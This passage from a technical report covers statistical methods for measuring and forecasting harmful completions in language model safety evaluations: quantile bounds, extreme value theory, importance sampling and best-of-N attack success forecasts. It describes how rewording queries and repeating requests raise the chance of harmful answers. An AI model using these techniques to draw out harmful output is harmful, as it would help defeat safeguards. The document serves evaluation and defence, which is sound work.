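Their outcomes were right or wrong answers, but whether a batch exceeds a count is also a yes-or-no outcome. For each count y, an evaluator can fit the same model to the number of batches per prompt with more than y harmful completions and obtain an upper limit for P(Y > y), then report the smallest y whose limit is at most 5%. The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the data came from the model that method assumed, although the researchers also tried different priors. With 40 prompts and only ten batches above a count of 3, the data provide little information about how much prompts differ, so the prior would have considerable influence.

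Even without clusters, Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation covered the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. They prefer Bayesian or Wilson intervals to Clopper–Pearson intervals, which they consider too wide. In the running example, this choice doesn't change the limit for Q(0.95), which is again 5. With a uniform prior, the probability that P(Y > 4) is at most 5% is 94%, just short of the required 95%.

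With many prompts, the band method of Chernozhukov and colleagues can allow for clusters. In the Oregon study, winning the lottery made a person's whole household eligible for insurance, so Chernozhukov and colleagues gave all members of a household the same random weight in each bootstrap sample. An evaluator can likewise give all batches of a prompt the same weight. If two model versions answered the same prompts, each prompt should have the same weight for both versions. This pairing will barely narrow the limits for the difference between the two versions' quantiles, because subtracting one interval from the other still allows for opposite errors in the two quantiles.

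Successive counts in a monitoring log are also dependent, and the usual remedy is to resample the log in blocks of successive counts. Jentsch and Leucht simulated counts in which each value had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. Intervals for the mid-median computed as if the counts were independent covered the true value 74% to 81% of the time. With block resampling, coverage was 83% for the smallest samples and at most 95% for larger ones.

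For the ordinary median, resampling single observations is valid in the limit even with dependent data, but this does little to ensure good coverage in small samples. With 100 observations and a true median of 4, coverage was about 80% with either kind of resampling.

### Bounds built for machine learning

Machine learning researchers have developed similar limits for choosing a system's settings. For example, a developer might want the most permissive safety filter for which the 0.95 quantile of harmful completions per batch is at most 2. The developer runs the system on a calibration set, calculates an upper confidence limit for the quantile at each setting, and picks the most permissive setting whose limit is at most 2. These methods use a loss, which measures how bad an outcome is. A harm count can serve as the loss if the methods' proofs allow ties.

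Snell and colleagues introduced quantile risk control in 2022. The method builds a lower confidence curve for F from numbers b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, chosen so that, with 95% probability, F at the i-th smallest loss is at least bᵢ for every i. This curve gives upper limits for quantiles, and it also bounds the mean, the tail mean and any other weighted average of quantiles.

Their proof holds for any distribution, including one for counts, because a count can be generated from a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 by setting Y = Q(U). F(Q(U)) is at least U by the definition of Q, so any lower limit that holds for n sorted uniform numbers also holds for F at n sorted counts. Ties make F(Q(U)) larger than U, so the limit becomes more conservative but stays valid.

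Versions of the method differ in how they spread the permitted error over the sorted losses. One version puts it all on a single position, which for a quantile gives the sorted-count limit, 5 in the running example. Versions based on the Berk–Jones statistic spread it over many positions, which suits an average over a range of levels. To cover several settings at once, Snell and colleagues divide the permitted error by the number of settings. With ten settings, each limit needs 99.5% confidence, which raises the limit in the running example from 5 to 6 and the minimum sample for Q(0.95) from 59 batches to 104. In 2023, Prompt Risk Control applied these bounds to language models, with candidate prompts as the settings.

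The bounds are often far too cautious for averages over the tail. In 2025, Catherine Chen, Jingyan Shen and two co-authors proposed conformal tail risk control, which replaces the guaranteed band with a normal approximation. The method estimates the risk from the sorted losses and adds a multiple of the estimated standard error. For a single quantile, calculating that standard error requires a density, which a count does not have. A tail mean avoids this problem, but if τ is at the edge of a step, its errors are not normally distributed, even in large samples.

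*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) aims for a finite-sample guarantee that is less conservative. The n calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If m future losses come from the same distribution and there are no ties, every way of distributing them among the bins has the same probability, m!·n!/(m + n)!. For example, with three calibration losses and two future ones, there are ten possible arrangements, so the probability that both future losses exceed all three calibration losses is 10%.

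The method assigns every future loss the highest value in its bin and calculates the risk of each arrangement. The 95% bound is the value that 95% of arrangements do not exceed. When there are too many arrangements to list, the researchers sample them at random.

This bounds the risk in a particular set of future batches, which may be what a review team needs. For the next 200 batches from the model in the running example, the 95% upper limit for the 0.95 quantile of those batches' counts is the 197th smallest calibration count, which is 5. As the number of future batches grows, the bound becomes the 196th smallest calibration count, the same as the sorted-count limit.

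The paper's appendix gives a separate formula for an unlimited number of future losses, but that formula assigns each bin its lowest value instead of its highest. In the running example, it would return 4, which has only 93.8% guaranteed confidence. Evaluators should use the upper end of each bin, as the main method does.

Shi and colleagues break ties between losses by comparing their inputs in a fixed order. This changes which bin a loss belongs to but not the value the method assigns to it, so the bound remains valid. However, they assume that no two inputs are identical, and two batches of the same prompt have the same input. Giving each batch a random number to break ties would solve this, but the batches would still have to be independent.

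The experiments compared the methods on images of tumours, photographs with several labels and emotions in online comments. The loss was the share of correct labels that the system missed. Each experiment ran 1,000 times, with 200 examples in each calibration set and a required confidence of 90%. The table shows how often the risk in the test set stayed within the target, where the risk is either the mean of the worst 20% of losses or the average of the loss quantiles between levels 0.85 and 0.95.

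| Method | Share of trials within the target | Valid for a count's quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile risk control, single position | 100% | Yes |
| Quantile risk control, Berk–Jones | 100% | Yes |
| Conformal tail risk control (tail mean only) | 84% | No |
| Occupancy-based control | 90% to 96% | Yes, if ties are broken at random |

If a method only has to stay within the target in 90% of trials but does so in every trial, its settings are stricter than necessary. On the photographs, occupancy-based control reduced the average distance between actual and target risk from 0.309 to 0.066 for the average quantile. Conformal tail risk control failed to reach 90% on all three data sets.

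The occupancy-based method stayed within its target more often than the required 90%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the loss not being continuous. Their proof that the bound approaches the best possible one requires a density that is never close to zero, and counts do not meet this condition. With simulated continuous losses, coverage approached 90% as the calibration set grew. They have not shown how conservative the method remains for a count that is usually zero.

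Choosing a setting with this method also requires that a stricter setting never increases any loss. A filter that removes completions from a fixed set meets this condition. If the developer generates new completions for each setting, random variation can make a stricter filter look worse, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Both guaranteed methods for tail means need a maximum possible loss, which is 500 harmful completions per batch in the running example. With 95% confidence, an evaluator can conclude from 200 batches only that at most 1.5% of future batches will exceed the largest observed count. If each batch above that count contained 500 harmful completions, these batches alone would contribute about 149 to the tail mean of the worst 5%. The observed tail mean is 5.9, so such a bound is useless for planning unless the evaluator can justify a much lower maximum.

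## Estimating quantiles beyond the largest observed count

With 200 batches, an evaluator can give a 95% upper confidence limit only for quantiles up to level 0.985. A developer who expects to run a million batches may need the 0.999 or 0.9999 quantile. In the running example, the sample estimate of both is 14, the largest count observed, and the same is true at any higher level. To get a different estimate, the evaluator must assume some relationship between the observed tail and the part beyond it.

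### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with outcomes more extreme than those in the data. Its most common method has four steps.

1. Choose a high threshold u and keep only the outcomes that reach it.
2. Subtract u from each of them to get the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, under which P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).
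4. Multiply this by the share of outcomes that reached u, and find the value at which the product equals 1 − τ.

The parameter σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail that falls like a power of x, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a maximum value.

The method relies on a limit theorem. *Discrete Extremes* (Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky, 2017) explains that if the rescaled excesses approach any limiting distribution as u rises, that limit must be a generalised Pareto distribution. Most common continuous distributions meet this condition. The approximation can still be poor if u is too low, for example if the outcomes are normally distributed and u is near their 90th percentile.

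### Why counts are different

A count with no upper limit meets the condition only if P(Y > y + 1)/P(Y > y) approaches 1 as y grows, so that raising a high threshold by one event hardly changes the probability of exceeding it. Poisson, geometric and negative binomial counts don't meet this condition. The generalised Pareto distribution is also continuous, so it doesn't allow for ties.

For a Poisson count, the ratio approaches 0. Clive Anderson proved in 1970 that, as n grows, the largest of n such counts becomes almost certain to be one of two neighbouring whole numbers, so no rescaling can give it an ordinary limiting distribution. *A Clustering Law for Some Discrete Order Statistics* (Sethuraman, 2003) shows that the maximum concentrates on two values in this way if and only if the ratio tends to 0. With the running example's mean of 0.815, the Poisson model gives the following results.

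| Batches | Most likely pair for the largest count | Probability of that pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 or 5 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 6 or 7 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 or 9 | 89% |

Geometric counts behave differently because their ratio is constant. Each time n grows by a fixed factor, the distribution of the maximum moves up by one, and between these points its shape changes and then returns to what it was. *On the maximum of periodic integer-valued sequences* calls this behaviour quasi-stable.

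The usual theory can still apply when the mean count is large. A Poisson distribution with a large mean is close to normal, and the maximum of many normal variables has a limiting distribution, the Gumbel. *Maxima of Poisson-like Variables and Related Triangular Arrays* (Anderson, Coles and Hüsler, 1997) proves that the maximum of n Poisson counts has the same limit if the mean grows fast enough as n increases. Growth faster than (log n)³ is enough for the simplest version of the result. Anderson, Coles and Hüsler wanted to model peaks in background radiation, which British monitoring stations recorded as ten-minute counts. Those counts may be large enough for the result to help, but a harm count that averages less than one per batch is not.

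### The discrete generalised Pareto distribution

Hitz and colleagues treat a count as a hidden continuous value rounded down to a whole number, and assume that the hidden value has generalised Pareto excesses. The count then satisfies

P(Y ≥ u + k | Y ≥ u) = (1 + ξk/σ)^(−1/ξ), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The probability of exactly u + k is the difference between two successive values of this formula. Poisson, geometric and negative binomial counts can be written as rounded values of this kind. The distribution is geometric when ξ = 0. In simulations by Hitz and colleagues, the discrete version outperformed the continuous one when there were many ties and gave similar results otherwise. For Poisson counts, however, the limit carries little information, because when u is large, nearly all counts of at least u are exactly u.

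In the running example, 36 batches have at least 2 harmful completions. The best-fitting ξ for these batches is about 0.27, but very different values fit almost as well. The table gives the quantiles for three values of ξ, each with its best-fitting σ.

| Shape ξ | Expected batches above 5 (observed: 3) | Q(0.999) | Q(0.9999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 28 | 91 |

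The likelihood at ξ = 0.25 is about four times that at ξ = 0 and 1.5 times that at ξ = 0.5. These differences are too small to rule out either alternative, yet the estimates of Q(0.9999) differ by a factor of six. The three curves nearly agree within the range of the data and diverge beyond it.

The evaluator must also choose u. A high threshold leaves few batches to fit, and a low one includes batches that provide little information about the tail. *An extended generalized Pareto regression model for count data* (2022) avoids this choice by fitting one distribution to all the counts, with a generalised Pareto form in the upper tail. But the many low counts then influence the fit, as they do in any parametric model.

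### From query probabilities to a count quantile

A count of zero looks the same whether harm was almost certain not to happen or could easily have happened. An evaluator can learn more by estimating the probability that each query (a prompt sent to the model) produces a harmful completion. These probabilities are continuous, so the usual extreme value theory can apply to them, and the evaluator can derive the distribution of the count from them.

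Suppose that a deployment receives 1,000 different queries, once each.

| Queries | Probability of harm for each | Expected harmful completions |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| 80 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| 19 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

To find the distribution of the count, start with P(0) = 1 and add the queries one at a time. A query with probability p changes the distribution to

new P(k) = (1 − p)·P(k) + p·P(k − 1).

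After the 999 safer queries, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 harmful completions are 0.697, 0.252, 0.045 and 0.005. The last query has a 0.5 probability of producing a harmful completion, so the probability of exactly 2 across all 1,000 queries is half of 0.045 plus half of 0.252, or 0.149. The cumulative probabilities for all 1,000 queries are 0.348 at 0, 0.823 at 1, 0.972 at 2 and 0.997 at 3, so the 0.99 quantile is 3.

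This result depends on how the queries arrive, just as batch quantiles depend on how completions are grouped. The three cases below all have a mean of 0.86.

| Source of the 1,000 completions | Q(0.99) |
|---|---|
| Each query on the list once | 3 |
| 1,000 independent random draws from the list | 4 |
| One random query, sent 1,000 times | 10 |

If each query is drawn independently, the harm count is binomial and depends only on the average probability of harm. If one query is repeated, the upper tail of the count depends directly on the upper tail of the harm probabilities across queries.

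The hard part is estimating the probabilities of queries the evaluator has not tested. A random sample of 100 queries from this list would miss the most dangerous one 90% of the time. Without that query, the list's 0.99 quantile is 2.

### Forecasting the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in an evaluation to the more dangerous ones that a larger deployment would include. They convert each query's probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then assume that at high scores the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is a straight line:

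log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the log of the probability of exceeding a given score falls approximately linearly in the upper tail. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, extends it, and converts the result back into probabilities.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. The values of −log p are 6.91 and 4.61, so a tenfold increase in queries reduces −log p by a third. Extending the line gives −log p values of 3.07 for one query in 10,000 and 2.05 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of 0.046 and 0.13.

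To simulate a deployment, they draw a random level for each query and look up the probability at that level. They use the observed quantiles up to level 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of evaluation queries, and the forecast line above that. They report the probability of at least one harmful output, which is the exceedance probability at a count of zero. An evaluator can estimate any quantile of the count from the same simulation by drawing an outcome for each query, adding up the harms, and repeating many times.

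The main experiments used queries about 19 hazardous substances and four Claude models. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, this was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which the researchers could compute without sampling. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

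The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. When 1,000 queries were used to forecast the probability of at least one harmful output among up to 500,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

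An error of this size can change a count quantile. If a forecast put the most dangerous query in the example above at 0.01 instead of 0.5, the 0.99 quantile would be 2 instead of 3.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on probabilities estimated by sampling whole answers and checking them for a keyword. In this test the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but the forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries. None of the experiments reached the billions of queries that a popular model receives.

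*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors come from. Part of the error comes from noise in the highest scores, which usually pushes the forecast up when the line is fitted to ten points. This is consistent with the low share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. Another part comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the true tail is heavier than the straight line allows, and too high if it is lighter. The forecast also tends to be too low when the evaluation contains no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of query.

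They tested the forecast on real user prompts labeled as toxic, measuring the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models. In one case, chosen for its large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are dangerous for evaluators because they make a model look safer than it is. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their tails are easier to forecast. In a test in which models had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60.

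### Measuring small probabilities

Forecasts of this kind need accurate probabilities for individual queries, and estimating them by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful queries to five open-weight models and drew 10,000 answers to each. With a single answer per query, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries. With 10,000 answers per query, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of the queries. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

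They reduced the cost with importance sampling. The evaluator draws answers from a modified copy of the model that produces harm more often, and corrects for the change by weighting each answer:

estimated probability = average of [harm × P(answer under the original model)/P(answer under the copy)],

where harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If an answer is 100 times as likely under the copy, each occurrence counts as 0.01. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the copy can produce every answer that the original can. Its variance depends on how well the copy matches the original model's harmful answers.

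With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴. With direct sampling, a set of 500 answers would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison is weak at 10⁻⁴ because even 10,000 direct samples contain only one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time. It also left out queries for which direct sampling found no harm, which makes the remaining direct estimates too high on average. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators usually cannot apply it to closed models.

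Small changes in wording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording. The largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but fresh samples confirmed the general pattern. In a subset of 100 queries, Llama-3.1-8B produced harm within 100 answers for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the most dangerous ones. The probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from everyone who asks the same question.

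To forecast the risk from unseen queries, they split the 7,725 reworded queries at random, using 30% for evaluation and 70% as a simulated deployment. If F(t) is the share of evaluation queries with a probability of harm of at most t, then

P(at least one of n new queries has a probability above t) = 1 − F(t)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of queries are above t, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries is above it. The forecasts closely matched the simulated deployment. But almost every original query had rewordings on both sides of the split, so the test did not measure how well the method works on new topics. The forecast also uses the observed F without extending its tail, so the formula gives a risk of zero if t is above every probability in the evaluation.

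### Forecasting repeated attempts

Someone who wants a harmful answer can also send the same request many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful queries that succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that the success probability per attempt varies between queries according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β, so the number of successes per query is beta-binomial. For large N, the share of queries with no success is then approximately

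[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).

The share of unsuccessful queries therefore falls as a power of N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derived the same rule for models' repeated attempts at benchmark problems, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) examined ways to fit the beta distribution. The exponent α describes how many queries have a success probability close to zero. This forecast thus depends on the lower tail of the probabilities, not the upper tail, which determines how bad the worst query is.

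Feng and colleagues estimate α from n attempts per query and use the observed share of successful queries, s(n), as the starting point:

forecast s(N) = 1 − (1 − s(n))·(n/N)^α.

If 60% of queries succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%.

Tests of this method covered 159 queries, three ways of generating attempts, two target models and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per query, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simple alternative, which uses each query's observed success rate as its true probability, had an average error of 12.04 points. It does badly because it predicts that a query with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. Evaluations with few attempts can also rank risks in the wrong order. One way of generating attempts was less successful than another on the first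 attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

These forecasts extrapolate to more attempts on a fixed set of queries, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well they would work on new queries. They also predict an average share of queries rather than an upper quantile of the harm count. The evaluator would have to calculate that quantile from the fitted beta-binomial distribution, and the experiments did not test whether that calculation is accurate.

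### Changes in the query mix

Every method above assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the mix of queries changes, and Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters may change with the queries. In the example of 1,000 queries, suppose that the share with a probability of 0.5 rises from one to three in 1,000. With independent draws, the 0.99 quantile rises from 4 to 6. But 74% of 100-query evaluations drawn from the new mix would still contain none of these dangerous queries.

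Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extreme quantiles. In their password test, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they based it on only the mildest kind of prompt and applied it to the other kinds.

Sampling methods that reach further into the tail have the same limitation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of extremely long or repetitive answers in stages of increasing severity. If 10% of prompts reach the first level, 10% of those reach the second, and 30% of those reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the results varied substantially with the distribution of artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues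 say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They also note that OpenAI's simulations of real deployments start from more realistic conversations but lose precision when events are very rare.

### Judge error in the tail

The earlier judge wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless answers, so a query with a true probability of 10⁻⁴ appears to have a probability of about 0.0021, 21 times too high. Over 1,000 attempts each, 86% of completely harmless queries would appear to succeed at least once. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates the probability that the judge flags an answer.

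If the judge consistently misreads one kind of query, that kind may supply most of the ten highest scores and determine the forecast line. A judge that misses harms can also hide the most dangerous queries. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the choice of judge sometimes affected the results more than extrapolation error did. For one set of attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found that 97.6% of queries succeeded within 1,000 attempts, and the other found 88.0%. The forecasts were off by only 1.2 and 0.9 percentage points, respectively.

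### Dependence between queries

Users copy prompts from each other, so a dangerous query may arrive thousands of times. A forecast that treats queries as independent draws then underestimates the upper quantile, even if its estimates of the individual probabilities are perfect. In the table above, repeating one query raised the 0.99 quantile from 4 to 10 without changing the mean.

Dependence also reduces the information in the evaluation, as it does when batches share prompts. If the ten highest scores all come from rewordings of one request, the fitted line describes that request rather than the tail of all requests. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a variance factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ for n attempts on the same query, the same factor as for batches that share prompts. If ρ is 0.3, 100 attempts on each of 159 queries estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 518 independent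 attempts.

### A tail shape that cannot be checked

Suppose an evaluator tries each query once and 10% succeed. Every query might have a 10% chance of success, or one query in ten might always succeed while the rest never do. After ten attempts per query, about 65% of queries would have succeeded at least once in the first case and 10% in the second. Testing more queries once each cannot distinguish these cases.

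Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With n attempts per query, the data determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success probabilities (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ). Except in special cases, distributions with the same first n moments can give different chances of at least one success in more than n attempts, even with unlimited queries.

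They measured the ambiguity with public data containing 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. From 16 attempts per problem, the highest and lowest possible values for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and over 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range for the mathematics benchmark MATH narrowed to about 3%. The 100 attempts that Feng and colleagues used may therefore leave little ambiguity for some sets of queries, but the range depends on details of the distribution that an evaluator does not know in advance. On another mathematics benchmark, a beta-binomial forecast understated the unsolved share by a factor of at least 85, an error that would overstate the risk in a safety evaluation.

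Singh and Singh also give limits that hold without assuming a beta distribution. If a share q of queries has no success in n attempts, the share with no success in N attempts is between q^(N/n) and q. In the earlier example, q was 40% after 100 attempts, so the share of queries that succeed within 1,000 attempts could be from 60% to 99.99%. The full set of counts would usually narrow these limits, which use only the share of queries with no success. The rest of the precision in the beta-binomial forecast of 80% comes from assuming a beta distribution.

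## What a truthful report of a count quantile contains

The methods in the earlier sections put the 0.95 quantile of the running example at 3, 3.05, 3.62, 4 and 6.5, among other values. A summary usually has room for only one of these numbers, and its readers won't know which rule produced it.

### The case against fractional quantiles

The argument against publishing a fractional quantile of a harm count has three premises.

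1. Readers take a published 0.95 quantile to mean that at least 95% of units have that count or less.
2. Only whole numbers can mark off a share of the units, because no unit has a fractional count.
3. An interpolated quantile belongs to a smoothed distribution, not to the one that produced the counts.

If all three hold, a fractional quantile will sometimes mislead readers about coverage, and will always suggest a precision that the counts don't have.

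A defender of fractional quantiles can reply that a quantile can be used to track a model over time, even if it isn't read as a statement about shares, and that a fractional quantile can reflect improvements that leave the whole number unchanged. If three of the five batches with 4 harmful completions had 3 instead, the ordinary 0.95 quantile would still be 3, but the mid-quantile would fall from 3.62 to 3.38.

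This index can also move the wrong way. If the batch with 6 harmful completions had only 5, the model would have done less harm, and the ordinary 0.99 quantile would fall from 6 to 5. But the 0.99 mid-quantile would rise from 7.5 to 8, because no batch would then have a count of 6 and the interpolation line would run from 5 to 9. An analyst can prevent this by drawing the curve through every whole number, including counts that no batch had, but then the original mid-quantile is 7 instead of 7.5. Anyone who publishes the index also has to state which counts the curve passes through.

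The objection to the second premise is that the difference hardly matters when a count takes many values. A Poisson count with mean 100 has a 0.95 quantile of 117, and only about 0.9% of units have exactly 117 events. A mid-quantile's coverage falls short by at most half of one such step, so the error here is under half a percentage point. Chernozhukov and colleagues still find it more transparent to work with the observed counts. Rounding a large count to a whole number also loses almost nothing, so reporting a fraction adds little in these cases. Most harm counts, however, are small, and in the running example a single step near the 0.95 quantile covers 4% of batches.

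Chen and colleagues accept the third premise, which a reviewer of their paper raised. They answered with Q_L, which is also a quantile of a smoothed distribution but always covers at least the stated share of units. This is a good reply because it shows that a quantile of another distribution can still support a true statement about the original one.

An evaluator has little reason to publish Q_L, because the ordinary quantile has the same guarantee and is a number of harmful completions that a batch can actually have. A cautious evaluator should publish an upper confidence limit, which, unlike Q_L, allows for sampling error.

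The argument therefore rules out a fractional value as the headline quantile of a small count, but still allows mid-quantiles in a regression or trend chart if the evaluator calls them mid-quantiles.

### Two pairs of models

Whole-number quantiles can also hide differences in how often models exceed them. Suppose model A is the model in the running example, and model B has also produced 200 batches of 500 completions. B has the same numbers of batches as A with 0, 1 and 2 harmful completions, but 15 with 3, two with 4 and one with 5. Both models have a 0.95 quantile of 3, although 5% of A's batches and only 1.5% of B's exceed 3.

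Models C and D have the opposite problem. Each has 1,000 batches, with counts in the same proportions as the running example except for one batch. In C, that batch has 3 harmful completions instead of 4, and in D, it has 4 instead of 3. F(3) is 0.951 for C and 0.949 for D, so the 0.95 quantile is 3 for C and 4 for D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 0.95 quantile | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
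| 95% upper limit for it | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Mid-quantile | 3.62 | 3.06 | 3.60 | 3.63 |
| Q_L | 4 | 3.53 | 3.98 | 4.04 |
| Batches above 3 | 5% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Tail mean of the worst 5% | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The ordinary quantile is misleading for both pairs. A team that can review three harmful completions per batch would fall behind more than three times as often with A as with B. C and D produced 814 and 816 harmful completions, and an evaluator would need about 186,000 batches from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4.9% and 5.1%. A reader who saw only their quantiles, 3 and 4, might conclude that D was a third worse than C.

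The fractional quantiles do better than the first row on both pairs, which is the best evidence in their favour. But every other row below the first also does better, and the share of batches above 3 can be reported without explaining how a curve was drawn. Even the ordinary quantile is adequate when reported with its upper limit, which is 5 for A, 3 for B, and 4 for both C and D.

None of these statistics proves that B is safer than A. If the two models behaved identically, their 13 batches with counts above 3 would split at least as unevenly as ten to three about 9% of the time.

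The two Craftax agents trained with violation budgets are a real example of a pair like A and B. Both had a 0.95 quantile of 1, but one exceeded it in 0.4% of episodes and the other in 1.3%.

A release rule that requires a 0.95 quantile of at most 3 would still pass C and fail D. Any rule with a cut-off treats some nearly identical models differently, and a fractional quantile would only move the cut-off. If the rule applied to the upper confidence limit instead, both models would fail, since 1,000 batches are too few to show that either meets the requirement.

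### Exceedance probabilities and tail means

An exceedance probability is the easiest of these statistics to put an error bar on, because it is a simple proportion. In the running example, 10 of the 200 batches have more than 3 harmful completions. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the true share is 2.4% to 9.0%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues prefer, is 2.7% to 9.0%, and the normal approximation gives 2.0% to 8.0%. When no batch exceeds the threshold, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, as Bowyer and colleagues warn. No batch has more than 14 harmful completions, so at that threshold the approximation gives 0% to 0%, while the exact interval is 0% to 1.8%.

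The threshold should come from outside the data, for example from the number of harmful completions a team can review. If the evaluator uses the sample's own 0.95 quantile, at most 5% of the sample's counts can exceed it, whatever the model does.

An exceedance probability doesn't measure how far the worst batches exceed the threshold. If the threshold is low, it can also fail to distinguish between models, because nearly all of them exceed it. Abhishek and colleagues found this with the probability that a response contains any harm. Averaged over the worst 5% of prompts, it was above 0.96 for most of their eleven models and close to 0.99 for several, while their measure of accumulated harm still separated the models clearly.

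The tail mean has the reverse weakness, since it measures severity but can obscure how often high counts occur. The worst ten batches in the running example average 5.9 harmful completions. Nine batches with 3 and one with 32 would give the same average, but only one batch in 200 would exceed 3, rather than ten in 200.

The tail mean also has a less reliable error bar. The usual large-sample formula uses the 0.95 quantile, which could be any number from 3 to 4 here. The standard error is 1.3 if the quantile is set to 3 and 1.1 if it is set to 4.

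Software can miscalculate the tail mean when counts tie. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short function that finds a quantile with NumPy and averages every value at or above it. In the running example, the function returns the correct 5.9, but only because NumPy's default method puts the quantile at 3.05, which excludes the batches with 3. If one of the batches with 4 had 3 instead, the function would include every batch with 3 and return 4.6, when the correct value is 5.8. An evaluator should therefore state how many batches went into the average.

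*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* argues that the mean is the right target when a good episode makes up for a bad one, as with a limit on average power use. Tail statistics are needed only when good episodes don't offset bad ones. In the wood-gathering task, the two agents with violation budgets had similar scores, but one went more than one unit over the allowance in 10% of episodes and the other did so in 55%.

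### A report for the running example

The following report uses the counts from the running example. The details about prompts, judging and review capacity are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and exposure | One batch of 500 answers to a single prompt |
| Sample | 200 batches, each with a different prompt drawn at random from the same source |
| Total | 163 harmful completions out of 100,000, or 0.815 per batch |
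| Judge | A language model flagged 163 completions. People confirmed all of them and found no harm in 1,500 random unflagged ones |
| Quantile rule | The smallest whole number that at least the stated share of batches do not exceed, with the level 0.95 fixed before the test |
| 0.95 quantile | 3. Two or fewer harmful completions in 91% of batches, three or fewer in 95% |
| Upper limit for the 0.95 quantile | 5, with 95% confidence |
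| Batches above the review capacity of 3 | 10 of 200, or 5% (exact 95% interval 2.4% to 9.0%) |
| Tail mean | 5.9 in the worst ten batches. The two highest counts were 9 and 14 |
| 0.99 quantile | 6 in the sample. No upper limit without assumptions about the tail, since that takes at least 299 batches |
| Data | The number of batches with each count |

In a summary, the evaluator could write: "In this test, 95% of batches had three or fewer harmful completions out of 500. We are 95% confident that at least 95% of similar batches would have five or fewer."

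The two shares beside the quantile show how close it is to changing. Without them, a reader couldn't distinguish this result, where F(3) is exactly 0.95, from model B's, where F(3) is 0.985.

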